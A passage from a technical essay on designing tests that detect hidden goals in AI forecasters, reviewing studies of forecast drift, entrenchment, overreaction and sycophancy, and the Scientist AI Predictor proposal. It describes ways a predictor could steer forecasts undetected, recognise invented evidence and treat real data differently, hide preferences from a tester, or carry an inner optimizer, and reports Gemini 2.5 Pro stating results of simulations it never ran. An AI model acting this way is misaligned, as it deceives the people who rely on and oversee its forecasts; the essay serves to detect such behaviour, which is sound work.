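Kim and colleagues describe the stable probabilities as the model's true belief, which it fails to reach at first. This is hard to accept given the second row, where Llama's lists, written without seeds, favoured the right answer much less often than its ordinary answers did. Either the instructions for writing a list or the drift itself made its answers worse, and they did not recover once the probabilities stabilised.

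### Training the drift away

The last row of the table comes from a model that Kim and colleagues fine-tuned to drift less. Their self-consistency loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = E_{k_1<k_2}\left[H\left(\hat p^{(k_2)}, \hat p^{(k_1)}\right)\right],$$

where $\hat p^{(k)}$ is the model's average prediction for the answer k lines ahead, and H is the cross-entropy, which is lowest when the two predictions match. Training treats the later prediction as fixed and adjusts the earlier one towards it. The training questions came only from CommonsenseQA, but drift fell substantially on all three sets and in both models. Accuracy hardly changed. Calibration improved in some comparisons and worsened in others, such as the five-seed results on TinyMMLU.

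This training teaches the model to pass the test, so low drift afterwards is weak evidence that its forecasts are honest. The training could also hide a preference, because a model that drifted from 0.4 to 0.6 would learn to forecast 0.6 from the start. Falck and colleagues also fine-tuned the smaller GPT-3 model on thousands of sequences like those in their tests. It improved but still failed some of the tests.

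### Averaging over the order of the data

One reply to these negative results is that the tests use the wrong standard. Chlon, Khamis and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization*, accept that language models are not exact Bayesians, because reordering the same examples can change the prediction. They ask instead how much accuracy the models lose as a result, measuring accuracy by log loss, the negative logarithm of the probability a predictor gave to what happened.

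For exchangeable data, they prove that a model's average excess loss over a Bayesian is the excess loss that remains when its predictions are averaged over all orders of the data, plus the extra loss from using a single order. After 256 coin flips, Qwen2.5 7B had an excess loss of 0.020 bits per prediction, and the 14B version had 0.011. On a closely related measure, averaging over orders reduced the gaps to about 0.002 and 0.001 bits. When they trained small models that received no position information, the order effect disappeared.

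These losses are small, but a predictor with losses this small could still consistently favour one side. If it reported 0.58 when a Bayesian would report 0.5, it would lose only about 0.02 bits, and the loss wouldn't show whether its errors tended in one direction. Chlon and colleagues also supplied the data the model predicted from, so its errors didn't feed back into its evidence.

Averaging over orders also does not fully answer Falck and colleagues. They shuffled the observed data before generating each continuation, so the drift they found did not come from one particular ordering.

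Averaging is legitimate only when order carries no information. Chlon and colleagues included a task in which the first example mattered most. Resetting the model's position information within each example raised its average loss on that task from 0.12 to 0.66. *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour* (2026) tested models trained to imitate people in psychology experiments. Shuffling earlier trials hardly affected the models' predictions of which object people would pick as the odd one out. It did affect predictions, as it should, in an experiment where each offer depended on the previous answer. Order often matters in news about a drug too, since a retraction makes no sense before the report it retracts.

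### Belief, copying or preference

Simulated evidence has a clear advantage over real outcomes for testing whether a predictor has goals, because it removes the predictor's mistakes about the world and leaves only how it expects to respond to evidence. The honest predictor that misjudged how often trials succeed drifts in real data but passes in a simulation, where it generates good results as often as it expects them. A predictor that deliberately tilted its beliefs about trials would also pass, for the same reason.

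Simulation also reduces the amount of real data a tester has to collect. To detect one-sided updating, a tester could use 65 simulated results for a single drug instead of real results for 65 drugs.

But a model can drift without preferring any outcome. Llama 2 and Mistral drifted towards 1 for hundreds of flips, with no apparent reason to prefer heads. Swapping the labels would help to distinguish a habit of writing "1" from a preference for heads. Falck and colleagues replaced the digits with random words, such as "tiger" and "hedgehog", and saw no important difference in the models' behaviour.

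Copying is a greater problem for interpreting a pass. A model that wrote each answer by repeating a random earlier one would behave exactly like the urn. Its predictions would have no drift once the list had begun, even if it had no belief about the question. The levelling off that Kim and colleagues observed could partly reflect copying, since the model has more to copy as the list grows. They tentatively suggest a feedback loop in which past answers give the model information about its own uncertainty. Copying could also explain the result with the seeds, since a model that copied them would recover the accuracy of its ordinary answers.

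The result is even harder to interpret because the instructions told the model to make each answer independent of the previous ones. A model that followed them perfectly would never change its probabilities, so it would pass the test without updating on anything. A model's earlier answer also gives it no new information about the question, whereas an imagined coin flip is at least supposed to be evidence about the coin.

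Copying does not fully explain the models' predictions. After reading one symbol in a four-symbol task, the models that Chlon and colleagues tested assigned a probability of up to 0.68 to the symbols they had not yet seen. A pure copier would have assigned those symbols zero probability. To measure copying in the multiple-choice test, a tester could replace the model's earlier answers with wrong ones and see how much its probabilities shift toward them.

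A test for goals would also need the model to generate one thing, such as trial results, and forecast another, such as approval. In the coin and multiple-choice experiments, the models predicted more of what they were already writing. The tester should check how often the model writes each trial result. A model that gives a good trial a 0.25 chance but writes good results half the time would show a drift of 0.1 in its approval forecast, even if it updated correctly on each result.

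Finally, the model must treat the imagined result as real. GPT-4's interface labels the model's own text, so Falck and colleagues requested one value at a time and moved it into the user's part of the prompt, where it looked like the rest of the data. A model that recognised its own invented trials could respond honestly to those and apply its floor only to real ones.

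## Measuring the updates models actually make

A tester can avoid relying on invented evidence by measuring how a model updates its beliefs in ordinary use. Researchers have tracked models' probabilities while the models reasoned through a question, read the results of experiments they had chosen, or heard a user's opinion. These studies measure the updates models actually made, so a model's wrong expectations about the evidence can look like faulty updating. Two of the studies reach opposite conclusions about how language models go wrong.

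### Reading beliefs from a chain of thought

The Martingale Score, which He and colleagues presented at the NeurIPS machine learning conference in 2025, is the slope M in the regression

$$b_{t+1} - b_t = a + M\,b_t + \text{error},$$

where $b_t$ is a model's probability at one step of its reasoning and $b_{t+1}$ is its probability at the next. They calculated it for six models of the time, including GPT-4o, DeepSeek R1 and Llama 4 Maverick. The questions came from three areas. Some were forecasting questions from Metaculus and Polymarket, and others were contested opinions from r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people invite counterarguments to their views. The rest asked whether a machine learning conference should accept a paper, given its abstract and reviews.

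He et al. used GPT-4o to read the models' reasoning and assign a probability for each step. They did not ask the models for their own probabilities because the confidence that models report is often inaccurate. GPT-4o's scores correlated at 0.75 to 0.78 with those of three other models, and at 0.88 and 0.72 with those of two people.

Each model either reasoned step by step or debated a copy of itself, under three system prompts. This gave 18 set-ups per area for each style of reasoning. The debate averages below are simple means of the individual results.

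| Questions | Step by step: positive slopes | Step by step: average | Debate: positive slopes | Debate: average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting | 18 of 18 | 0.037 | 6 of 18 | −0.010 |
| Paper review | 15 of 18 | 0.086 | 18 of 18 | 0.143 |
| Contested opinions | 18 of 18 | 0.103 | 17 of 18 | 0.072 |

Of the 54 step-by-step set-ups, 51 had positive slopes, which He and colleagues interpret as widespread entrenchment. The three exceptions all came from paper review, under a prompt that told the model to argue only for its existing belief. This is odd because that prompt was supposed to produce entrenchment. The published average of 0.086 seems to count those three slopes as positive, and counting them as negative gives 0.057. A prompt that told models to question their own opinions barely lowered the average slope, from 0.075 with no prompt to 0.072.

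The slopes apply to each step of reasoning, so even small ones can accumulate. Suppose a model starts with a belief of 0.8 and its beliefs tend to move away from 0.5. After five steps, a slope of 0.037 would move the belief to about 0.86, and a slope of 0.103 would move it to 0.99.

He and colleagues also compared the slopes with forecasting accuracy. Among step-by-step forecasts, set-ups with a slope near zero had an average squared error slightly below 0.25, which is what a constant forecast of 0.5 would score. At a slope of 0.04, the error was above 0.25. But the comparison used the absolute value of the slope, so −0.09 counted the same as +0.09. It therefore links error to predictable updates in general, and only indirectly to entrenchment. They found no such link in paper review, perhaps because acceptance decisions are noisy.

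### A positive slope without entrenchment

A coherent predictor can have a positive slope simply because it starts out underconfident. Suppose it divides drugs into two equal groups and gives each drug in the promising group a 0.6 probability of approval and each drug in the other group 0.4. It expects half the trials in each group to succeed.

| Group | Credence now | After a good trial | After a bad trial | Expected later credence | Trials that really succeed | Actual average later credence |
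|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Promising | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 75% | 0.7 |
| Other | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 25% | 0.3 |

This predictor expects no drift by its own probabilities. But it has underestimated how much the groups differ, so its credence rises by 0.1 on average in the promising group and falls by 0.1 in the other. The slope is 0.2/0.2 = 1, far steeper than any He and colleagues measured. If the predictor is right about what each trial result implies, 70 per cent of the promising drugs and 30 per cent of the others win approval, so its updates have made it more accurate.

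Much milder underconfidence could explain the published slopes. The slope would be 0.037 if the average credence in the promising group rose only from 0.6 to about 0.604 at each step and the average in the other group fell by the same amount.

Outcomes can help separate the two explanations. An underconfident predictor gets closer to the truth as it becomes more certain, while an entrenched one becomes more certain without becoming more accurate. He and colleagues found that updates tended slightly to move towards the truth, and that DeepSeek R1's did so more often than other models' updates. This suggests that some of the positive slope comes from underconfidence, but the link between steeper slopes and larger errors suggests that not all of it does. Most of the updates came from thinking alone, which the usual derivation of the martingale property does not cover.

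The judge could also have added to the slope. It was told to give its own opinion as an independent observer, so its scores show how persuasive it found the reasoning, which may differ from how certain the model that wrote the reasoning was. It was also supposed to score each step using only that step and the earlier ones, but it received the whole list at once and could see where the argument was heading.

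Even slight hindsight of this kind would produce a positive slope. Suppose true beliefs have variance V, changes in belief have variance D and cannot be predicted, and a fraction h of each coming change leaks into the score for the step before. The measured slope is then

$$\frac{h(1-h)D}{V + h^2D}.$$

If V is 0.04, D is 0.01 and h is 0.2, the slope is about 0.04, slightly more than the average for forecasting questions. Agreement between judges would not rule out such a mistake, because another judge shown the same list could also make it. A tester could avoid the problem by showing the judge one step at a time.

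### Overreaction in the laboratory

In *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains*, Akke, Yang and colleagues found negative slopes. They had five models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, search for the best candidate in seven laboratory datasets. In one, the model looked for the combination of chemicals, concentration and temperature that gave the highest yield. In each of ten rounds, it proposed a few combinations and then received their measured yields.

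A judge model, GPT-5-mini, read the reasoning from each round and estimated the probability the tested model gave to each option, such as a particular solvent, being part of the best combination. Akke and colleagues also estimated beliefs from how often each option appeared in the tested model's proposals. The two sets of estimates correlated at 0.76. In 35 per cent of rounds, an option the judge rated highest did not appear in the proposals, so the judge was not simply copying them.

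Every model overreacted in all six datasets where beliefs could be measured. High probabilities tended to fall, low ones tended to rise, and beliefs moved more than the reduction in uncertainty justified. The first results moved beliefs about three times as much as later ones did. The pattern was the same when the prompt replaced chemical names with generic labels, and when it disguised the task as a choice among things like cars and birds.

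A coherent predictor that starts out overconfident will also have a negative slope, which can look like overreaction even if it handles evidence perfectly. If it gives 0.8 to claims that come true 70 per cent of the time and 0.2 to claims that come true 30 per cent of the time, good evidence will move its average predictions towards 0.7 and 0.3, and its slope will be −0.2/0.6, or about −0.33.

Akke and colleagues report that the beliefs were overconfident, but their measure cannot establish this. They counted an option as a success if it ranked in the top third. In the protein datasets, the model chose among 20 amino acids at each position, so the probabilities of each being the best had to average 0.05. A large gap between those probabilities and a success rate of one in three was inevitable.

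### Correcting for noisy readings

Random error in measuring beliefs also produces a negative slope. Suppose a reading $b_t$ equals the true belief $\beta_t$ plus an independent error $\varepsilon_t$ with variance s². The measured change is then

$$b_{t+1} - b_t = (\beta_{t+1} - \beta_t) + \varepsilon_{t+1} - \varepsilon_t.$$

The error $\varepsilon_t$ raises the starting belief and lowers the change by the same amount. The true changes of a rational predictor are unrelated to its starting belief, so the covariance between the measured change and the measured starting belief is −s². A regression slope is this covariance divided by the variance of the starting readings, which is V + s². The slope is therefore

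$$M = \frac{-s^2}{V + s^2}.$$

If true beliefs have a variance of 0.04 and the errors a variance of 0.01, a perfectly rational predictor will have a slope of −0.01/0.05, or −0.2, because unusually high readings are more often too high than too low, and the error does not carry over to the next reading. The errors also add twice their variance (2s², here 0.02) to the excess movement at each step. Both measures would therefore suggest that a rational predictor was overreacting.

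To correct the slope, Akke and colleagues use the reading before the starting one:

$$\tilde M = \frac{\text{Cov}(b_{t+1} - b_t,\; b_{t-1})}{\text{Cov}(b_t,\; b_{t-1})}.$$

The error in $b_{t-1}$ does not appear in the later readings, so it no longer creates a false relationship. This method requires readings at three dates. With only two dates, a tester could take two independent readings at the first, calculate the change from one and use the other in place of $b_{t-1}$.

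Their correction for excess movement works because two consecutive changes share an error. If one reading is too high, the change before it is too large and the change after it is too small. For a rational predictor, the product of two consecutive changes averages −s² as a result. Multiplying that average by −2 gives the 2s² to subtract.

They checked both corrections on a simulated Bayesian with added noise. Without correction, its slope was −0.035 and its excess movement was 0.024, close to what the formulas predict. After correction, neither differed significantly from zero. Claude Opus 4.8 had found the bias in the earlier methods while looking for bugs, but its proposed fix did not fully remove it.

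These corrections can also remove real overreaction. The drug predictor that overshoots by 50 per cent goes from 0.4 to 0.85 and back to 0.7 after a good trial, or to 0.25 and back to 0.3 after a bad one. Its excess movement averages 0.0225 per step. The product of its two changes averages −0.0225, so the correction would subtract 0.045 and leave −0.0225, which would suggest entrenchment. The corrected slope has a similar weakness, because an overshoot that disappears by the next reading looks the same as a measurement error. The overreaction that Akke and colleagues found must therefore have lasted for more than one round, which makes their result more convincing. But a tester using these corrections could miss a predictor that exaggerated briefly while someone was making a decision.

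### Why the two studies disagree

Noise does not explain the disagreement. It makes slopes more negative, so correcting for it would steepen the positive slopes that He and colleagues found. With the variances above, a measured slope of 0.037 would imply a true slope of about 0.30. The real correction is probably smaller, because their judge scored all the steps in one response and may have made similar errors throughout, and those errors would mostly cancel when one score is subtracted from the next.

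Akke and colleagues suggest that the difference comes from the information available to the models. The study by He and colleagues gave models familiar topics and time to think, but usually no new data. In the laboratory tasks, new measurements arrived every round, and the models relied heavily on whatever data were in the prompt. They overreacted whether or not they knew they were doing chemistry, so prior knowledge alone does not seem to determine the direction of the error, but the arrival of data might. A model could become more convinced of its opinion when it had only its own arguments to consider, yet still overreact to a single new measurement.

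The two studies also measured beliefs differently. The laboratory judge read one round at a time, so it could not have used the hindsight that might have raised the slopes in the other study. Its probabilities for the options had to add up to 1, whereas the other study's came from separate yes-or-no questions. To find out how much these differences matter, someone would have to run both tasks with the same models and the same method of measuring beliefs.

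A predictor that steered every forecast towards 0.9 would have a negative slope, because forecasts further from 0.9 would have further to move. One that tried to make its first impressions seem right would have a positive slope. Ordinary errors can also produce either sign, so neither is good evidence of a goal.

A slope over many options can also hide a preference about one of them. Akke and colleagues found that GPT-5.4 and Qwen3.5 consistently avoided the best ligand, one of the chemicals in the reaction, in a test of 750 selections. Nothing suggests that either model had a motive, but a preference against one answer would look much the same, and a tester would have to examine the choices option by option to notice it.

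### When the user has an opinion

The models in these two studies had no user to please. Sycophancy, the tendency to agree with or flatter users, is one known influence on a model's answers other than evidence, but the Martingale Score does not seem to detect it well. He and colleagues tested a version of GPT-4o that OpenAI withdrew in 2025 because it was too sycophantic. On contested opinions, its slope was 0.070, compared with 0.067 for a version they tested the following week, although the prompts were not identical.

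Sycophancy is hard to measure because a user's opinion can be evidence. If the user works for the drug regulator and expects a drug to be approved, a predictor should raise its forecast. In *BASIL*, Atwell, Heydari and colleagues (2025) therefore asked each question in three ways. One version gave only the evidence, another added that a named person expected a certain outcome, and the last attributed the same belief to the user. The questions concerned how conversations would end, whether actions were moral, and whether behaviour was acceptable in a given country.

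The table shows how far each opinion moved the models' log odds. The last column applies the extra shift for a user to a forecast of 0.4.

| Model | Adding another person's opinion | Making it the user's opinion instead | A forecast of 0.4 becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | −0.04 | +1.16 | 0.68 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | −0.08 | +0.62 | 0.55 |
| Mistral 7B | +0.26 | +0.35 | 0.49 |
| Phi-4 14B | +0.18 | +0.20 | 0.45 |
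| GPT-4o mini | +0.32 | +0.08 | 0.42 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | +0.08 | +0.07 | 0.42 |

All six models moved significantly further towards an opinion when it was the user's than when it was another person's. The two Llama models moved slightly away from another person's opinion but strongly towards the same opinion from the user, which is hard to explain as a response to evidence. GPT-4o mini gave similar weight to both, so most of its movement could be ordinary trust in what people say.

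A user might sometimes know more than a stranger, for example about a conversation they took part in. Atwell and colleagues did not ask the models how likely a user would be to hold each opinion if it were true and if it were false. Without those probabilities, we cannot use Bayes' rule to calculate exactly how much extra weight the user deserves.

They did ask for the probabilities needed to update on the other evidence: the model's initial credence, and how likely the evidence would be if the outcome did or did not occur. From these they calculated what the model's credence should have been, and measured how far its answers were from that value before and after the user gave an opinion. If a model had already updated too much and the user pushed it further, its error rose by 0.03 to 0.21, depending on the model. If it had updated too little, the user's push reduced its error, mostly because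 raising a number that is too low usually brings it closer to the right value. These increases and decreases in error can offset each other. GPT-4o mini's error fell by 0.012 overall, even though users' opinions were influencing its answers.

Sycophancy can also cancel out of average drift if users are evenly divided, so a tester should group conversations according to the user's opinion.

Atwell and colleagues also trained the smallest Llama model on its most Bayesian answers. The training reduced the extra influence of the user's opinion from 1.16 to 0.12, but raised the influence of another person's opinion from about zero to 0.66.

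One of their methods for eliciting probabilities gives another reason to distrust self-forecasts. They asked models how many times out of ten they would call a claim true. Without any outside opinion, these answers had an average error of 0.43 relative to Bayes' rule, compared with 0.31 when the models stated a probability.

### Keeping pace with a Bayesian

A tester can avoid many of these uncertainties by calculating what a model ought to believe after each piece of evidence. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (Filbry, Melo and Gal, 2026) does this with a simulated laboratory called ProteinWorld. Each world has eight invented protein classes and six possible experiments, and the prompt includes all the probabilities needed to interpret the results. The model chooses an experiment, sees the result and gives a probability for each class, up to six times. A Bayesian reference starts from the same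 probabilities and sees the same results, so any difference between them comes from how the model updated.

They measured the difference by the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

$$\sum_i p_i \log\frac{p_i}{q_i},$$

where $p_i$ is the reference's probability for possibility i and $q_i$ is the model's. It is zero when the two agree exactly. In the drug example, the reference would give approval 0.3 after a bad trial. A predictor with a floor of 0.6 would have a divergence of 0.18, while one that responded only half as much as it should, reporting 0.35, would have a divergence of about 0.006.

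Without step-by-step reasoning, all five models moved far from the reference within a few experiments. A second Bayesian, which chose its own experiments, finally gave the true class at least 30 percentage points more probability than the models did. With reasoning, the three models that supported it came close to the exact answers, and Gemma 4 31B identified proteins as well as the Bayesian did. Gemma's remaining mistakes were mainly arithmetic errors.

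In a harder version, the right probabilities could only be approximated by simulation. Gemini 2.5 Pro recognised this, but without a way to run code it sometimes reported the results of simulations it had never run. With access to Python, it wrote a working simulation and almost matched the reference.

Filbry and colleagues also had models play Twenty Questions, where a player identifies an animal by asking yes-or-no questions. They built the reference probabilities from the model's own judgements of how likely each answer was for each animal, because no outside source could supply the right ones. Reasoning again brought the models much closer to the reference, and Gemma 4 31B stayed mostly consistent for up to ten questions.

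These results help interpret the overreaction that Akke and colleagues found. Their models also reasoned before answering but, unlike the models in ProteinWorld, were not told how much each measurement should count. Although the two studies used different models, together they suggest that reasoning models can apply Bayes' rule fairly well but have trouble judging how strong evidence is. If a model updated almost perfectly in ProteinWorld except when the evidence went against one particular conclusion, a lack of ability would be a poor explanation for the exception.

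Results also depend on whether a tester asks all the questions in one conversation. Filbry and colleagues elicited probabilities for related future events and looked for contradictions that a bettor could exploit. In separate conversations, most models gave contradictory answers in more than half of the scenarios. In a single conversation, Gemini 2.5 Pro did so in 10 per cent of them, and Gemma 4 31B in one of 30. The models could evidently keep their answers consistent when the conversation included the earlier ones, which supports asking the questions separately when looking for a hidden preference.

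Outside such simulated worlds, the Bayesian reference may be inaccurate. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (Murphy, 2026) compared two ways of updating on the same search results for 80 forecasting questions. In one, a model read the results and stated a new probability. In the other, a second model rated how typical the results would be if the event were going to happen and if it were not, and a formula based on Bayes' rule combined the ratings. The average squared error was 0.088 for the stated probabilities and 0.117 for the best version of the formula, compared with 0.136 before any searching.

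The formula worked best when each search result counted for about a third or less of its rated strength, probably because successive results often repeated the same information. Murphy chose that weighting using the same 80 questions, which should have favoured the formula, but its forecasts were still less accurate. A tester who treated the formula as the standard of rationality would have marked the more accurate forecasts as errors.

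One of Murphy's examples shows that a sensible sequence of forecasts can look erratic. The question was whether the website WorldAtlas would display the name "Gulf of America" before July 2025. The model's forecast began at 0.5, fell to 0.05 after the first search, and rose to 0.65 after the model read about the executive order renaming the gulf. Several more searches did not change it. Just before submitting its answer, the model combined two earlier observations, that the site's maps seemed to be fixed images and that someone would have to edit them by hand. It lowered its forecast to 0.28 without any new search result, and the name did not appear in time.

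The squared changes add up to 0.78, including the final move to zero when the question resolved. That is about three times the 0.25 a Bayesian would expect, but well below Augenblick and Rabin's 5 per cent threshold of 2.69. The largest unexplained change brought the forecast closer to the truth.

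## Designing a test for a predictor trained to have no goals

The language models in these experiments learned from human writing and, in most cases, from human approval. Copying, flattery and poor judgement of evidence could therefore all explain drift in their forecasts. Bengio and colleagues want to build a system, the Scientist AI Predictor, to which fewer of these explanations would apply. They set out the requirements for such a system and argue for its safety, but leave building one to later work.

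### What the Predictor learns from

The Predictor takes a statement and a context, and returns the probability that the statement is true in that context. Training pushes its answers towards a Bayesian posterior, obtained by conditioning a broad prior over causal models of the world on a fixed dataset. The training objective reaches its minimum only if every answer equals its posterior probability.

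Most entries in the dataset record that someone said something. If a manufacturer announces a successful drug trial, the dataset records the announcement, and the Predictor has to judge separately whether the trial succeeded. Only direct measurements, program outputs and proofs count as plain facts. This is meant to let the Predictor explain what people say without imitating them or their goals.

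No part of the training may depend on what happens after someone reads the Predictor's answers. Developers cannot reward a forecast for its effects, or choose between two versions by comparing how their forecasts worked out in use. If they later learn about those effects, they can only add them as ordinary records to the dataset for another training run. The Predictor is also stateless, so each answer depends only on the current query and not on earlier queries or answers.

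A separate program, the Scaffold, decides which answers to release. It withholds an answer if the Predictor estimates that releasing it would raise the risk of a specified harm too much. It also chooses among answers that would each come true if announced. Heitzig wants to replace this choice with a fixed rule. A tester should therefore question the Predictor directly. If the Scaffold withheld forecasts after bad trials, the released forecasts would seem to drift upwards even if the Predictor's own answers did not.

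### Why a dangerous Predictor should be rare

The safety argument concerns harms that no single mistake could cause. Bengio and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that gradually damages the mental health of 100 healthy users. If this took 100 crucial replies to each user, the Predictor would have to misjudge all 10,000 replies as safe. Suppose 1 per cent of predictors with similar overall accuracy would make any given one of these errors. If the errors were independent, the fraction that made all of them would be $0.01^{10000}$, or $10^{-20000}$.

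The general result is a bound:

$$P(\text{training produces a dangerous Predictor}) \le C \times R.$$

When the possible predictors are grouped by how far their answers are from the posterior, R is the largest fraction of dangerous predictors in any group before training starts. C is the most that training could multiply that fraction by. If one predictor in a billion were dangerous and training made them at most 1,000 times as common, the probability would be at most one in a million. Bengio and colleagues expect C to be small because nothing in the training rewards harm, so training could favour dangerous predictors only by accident.

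They acknowledge that nobody can calculate C or R directly in practice. The bound does not assume that the errors are independent, and they may not be. For example, a predictor that wrongly believed people recover quickly from distress would underestimate the harm of every reply for the same reason. They also concede in an appendix that dangerous predictors could be much more common if equally accurate predictors differ widely in the errors needed to make one dangerous.

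The Predictor's weights might also contain an inner optimizer, a process with goals of its own. Bengio and colleagues admit that it might give generally coherent explanations while steering the answers that matter for safety. They argue that to be dangerous, it would have to either reveal its planning in those explanations or keep up a coordinated pattern of errors, which training penalises.

Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, prove that no training method based only on feedback about behaviour is certain to produce an honest system. Even if the feedback is always correct, the system might learn to give the answers its evaluators would judge true. Friedl, Ward and colleagues say their results also apply to Scientist AI. Bengio and colleagues claim that danger is unlikely, not that honesty is certain, so both results can hold. A tester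 still has reason to look for the coordinated errors directly.

### Two ways to give the Predictor a later belief

The Predictor has no memory, so the probability it gives that a drug will be approved changes only if someone adds a statement to the query's context or retrains it on a larger dataset.

| | Adding a statement to the context | Retraining on a larger dataset |
|---|---|---|
| What changes | The query | The Predictor's weights |
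| Main sources of noise | Wording, and the sampling of possible explanations | The random starting weights, and everything else in the new data |
| Main comparison | The current answer with the weighted average of its answers in each possible context | The old answer with the new one, over several training runs |

When the trial result is given to the Predictor as an added statement, one of the earlier comparisons is no longer available. The Predictor's forecast of approval supposing a bad trial and its forecast after a bad trial are answers to the same query, so they must agree. An ordinary model could give 0.3 supposing a bad trial and then 0.6 after one, but a stateless Predictor could do so only if the real record differed from the hypothetical one in some detail, such as a date or a named source. To check whether such details change the forecast, the tester can write a realistic record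 of each possible result in advance, then substitute the real record when it arrives.

The Predictor can answer directly or by averaging over possible explanations that another model, the Explainer, proposes. Bengio and colleagues warn that the direct answers may be incoherent, so a tester should try both methods.

After retraining, the later report comes from a different set of weights, so forecasts may change even without new evidence. To estimate how much, a tester can retrain the Predictor on the old dataset from a different random start. With a small enough system, the tester could also train one copy with a record of a good trial added and another with a record of a bad trial. The average of the two copies' forecasts, weighted by the probability the original Predictor gives each result, should equal the original's current forecast.

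This comparison has to allow for unpublished results, because a record in the dataset shows both what happened and that someone collected it. Suppose a quarter of trials succeed, and manufacturers publish every success but only half the failures. The Predictor then expects a published success with probability 0.25, a published failure with probability 0.375 and no publication with probability 0.375. Since every success is published, an unpublished result must be a failure. If the Predictor would forecast 0.7 after a success and 0.3 after a failure, its expected forecast is 0.25 × 0.7 + 0.75 × 0.3 = 0.4, equal to its current forecast. A tester who left out the unpublished trials would get an average of 0.46 and report a drift of 0.06 that did not exist.

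Retraining also makes it easy to overestimate the amount of evidence. If the new run happened to produce a more optimistic Predictor, thousands of forecasts could rise together for that one reason. Several training runs on the new data would show how large these chance shifts are.

### Running the test

The same steps work for the Predictor and for an ordinary language model:

1. Choose the questions, the evidence and the outcomes the predictor might favour before seeing any answers.
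2. In separate sessions, ask for the current forecast, the probability of each piece of evidence with the forecast conditional on it, and what the predictor expects to report later. When the evidence arrives, ask for the later report.
3. Ask each question in several wordings to measure noise.
4. Compare each later report with the conditional forecast for the result that occurred, then compare the averages.
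5. Check whether the gaps favour the same kind of outcome across unrelated questions.

The tester should choose the evidence, because a predictor that chose its own could steer without any drift. The evidence should not be an action that someone will take or avoid because of the forecasts. *Joint Scoring Rules* (2024) points out that a predictor can influence which action people take by misreporting the consequences of each one. Keeping the forecasts secret until the questions resolve removes most of this influence.

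Bengio and colleagues argue that a dangerous Predictor would underestimate harm, so the test questions should resemble those the Scaffold uses to determine whether to release an answer. Drug approvals alone would therefore be a poor topic. A tester could, for example, ask how likely a chatbot is to harm its users, before and after an audit of its conversations. Similar questions with nothing at stake would serve as a comparison.

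The tester can get the self-forecast by asking the Predictor what its next version will report. This is an ordinary query because the formal language that Bengio and colleagues define includes statements about the forecasts released by versions trained on other datasets.

*Latent Coherence* (Potash, 2026), motivated by Scientist AI, carried out part of this procedure on seven language models. The models read records and had to infer a fact that the records did not state. In one kind of question, they saw how often a source's past reports had been right, and had to judge whether the source was careful and whether its latest claim was true. In separate conversations, Potash asked for the probability of the claim, of each possible hidden fact, and of the claim given each of those facts.

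Rewording the questions distinguished random variation from contradictions that persisted. Paleka and colleagues had left estimating a particular forecaster's noise to future work. If question i has an average gap of $\bar r_i$ over three wordings, and rewording adds noise with variance σ², the size of the persistent gap over n questions is

$$\sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum_i \bar r_i^{\,2} - \frac{\sigma^2}{3}}.$$

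The results in the table are in log odds, where 0.1 is about 2.5 percentage points near a probability of 0.5. A positive lean means the direct answers tended to be higher than the weighted averages.

| Model | Average gap | Noise from rewording | Persistent gap | Lean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.08 | 0.16 | 0.08 | −0.01 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.12 | 0.34 | 0.00 | +0.01 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 0.15 | 0.30 | 0.27 | +0.08 |
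| Grok 4.7 | 0.21 | 0.51 | 0.21 | +0.05 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.26 | 0.50 | 0.28 | −0.11 |
| GLM 5.3 | 0.26 | 0.53 | 0.11 | −0.07 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.37 | 0.64 | 0.35 | +0.14 |

Gemini and GLM had the same average gap, but most of GLM's gap came from noise. Gemini's answers contradicted each other in much the same way however Potash worded the question. In most models, the direction of the gap varied from question to question, so the overall lean in either direction was small.

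Even these small leans could be mistaken for steering. The one-sided predictor, which underreacts to bad news about a drug, would have a lean of −0.15 if it openly stated its later forecasts in advance, while Gemini had a lean of −0.11 on questions that gave it no apparent reason to prefer any answer.

The tester can ask about refusal as well as approval to calculate how much of a gap comes from a preference for approval and how much from a habit of raising conditional forecasts whatever the question is about. Suppose the average gap between the conditional forecasts and the current forecast is +0.0675 for approval and −0.0075 for refusal. The preference accounts for half the difference between these gaps, or 0.0375, and the habit accounts for half their sum, or 0.03.

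Bengio and colleagues use symmetry in a similar way to define what it means for a predictor not to favour any outcome. In one example, a number moves up or down by one at each step, and the Predictor's published forecast influences the direction. If up and down differ only in their labels, a Predictor without a preference must treat positions on opposite sides of zero as mirror images. It therefore could not push the number towards +3 from both sides, but it could still push the number towards zero, which is its own mirror image. They warn that this property is hard to test from answers alone, but a tester could build artificial questions that have this symmetry.

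A tester can also vary what they tell the model about how people will use its answers. In *Seeing the Goal, Missing the Truth* (2026), a language model scored the sentiment of companies' earnings calls, and some prompts added that the scores would help predict share prices or earnings. When asking for the probability that a drug will be approved, the tester might add that investors will act on the forecast. If the tester keeps the forecast secret, this addition should not change the predicted probability.

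Mistaken beliefs about the world are harder to rule out. Levine (2026) notes in *Math for AI Safety* that the same behaviour can fit many combinations of beliefs and goals. Questions like Potash's help because the records determine the right probability, and the most explicit versions state every number needed to calculate it. If a model's answers still leaned towards one outcome on those versions, and it got similar calculations right elsewhere, ignorance would be a weaker explanation.

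### How many updates are enough

To catch a predictor that hides how it will respond to real news, the tester needs realised updates.

The one-sided predictor's changes of +0.3 and −0.05 average 0.0375, with a standard deviation of about 0.152. With the 65 drugs that put this drift two standard errors from zero, chance would still take the measured drift below that level about half the time. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting it with a two-sided test at the 5 per cent level, the tester needs

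$$n \approx \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2 \times 0.152^2}{0.0375^2} \approx 130$$

independent updates. Noise raises the number. If each forecast has a random error with a standard deviation of 0.05, the tester needs about 156 updates, and with 0.06, nearly 170. Asking each question four times and averaging the answers would reduce 156 to about 135, provided the errors were independent.

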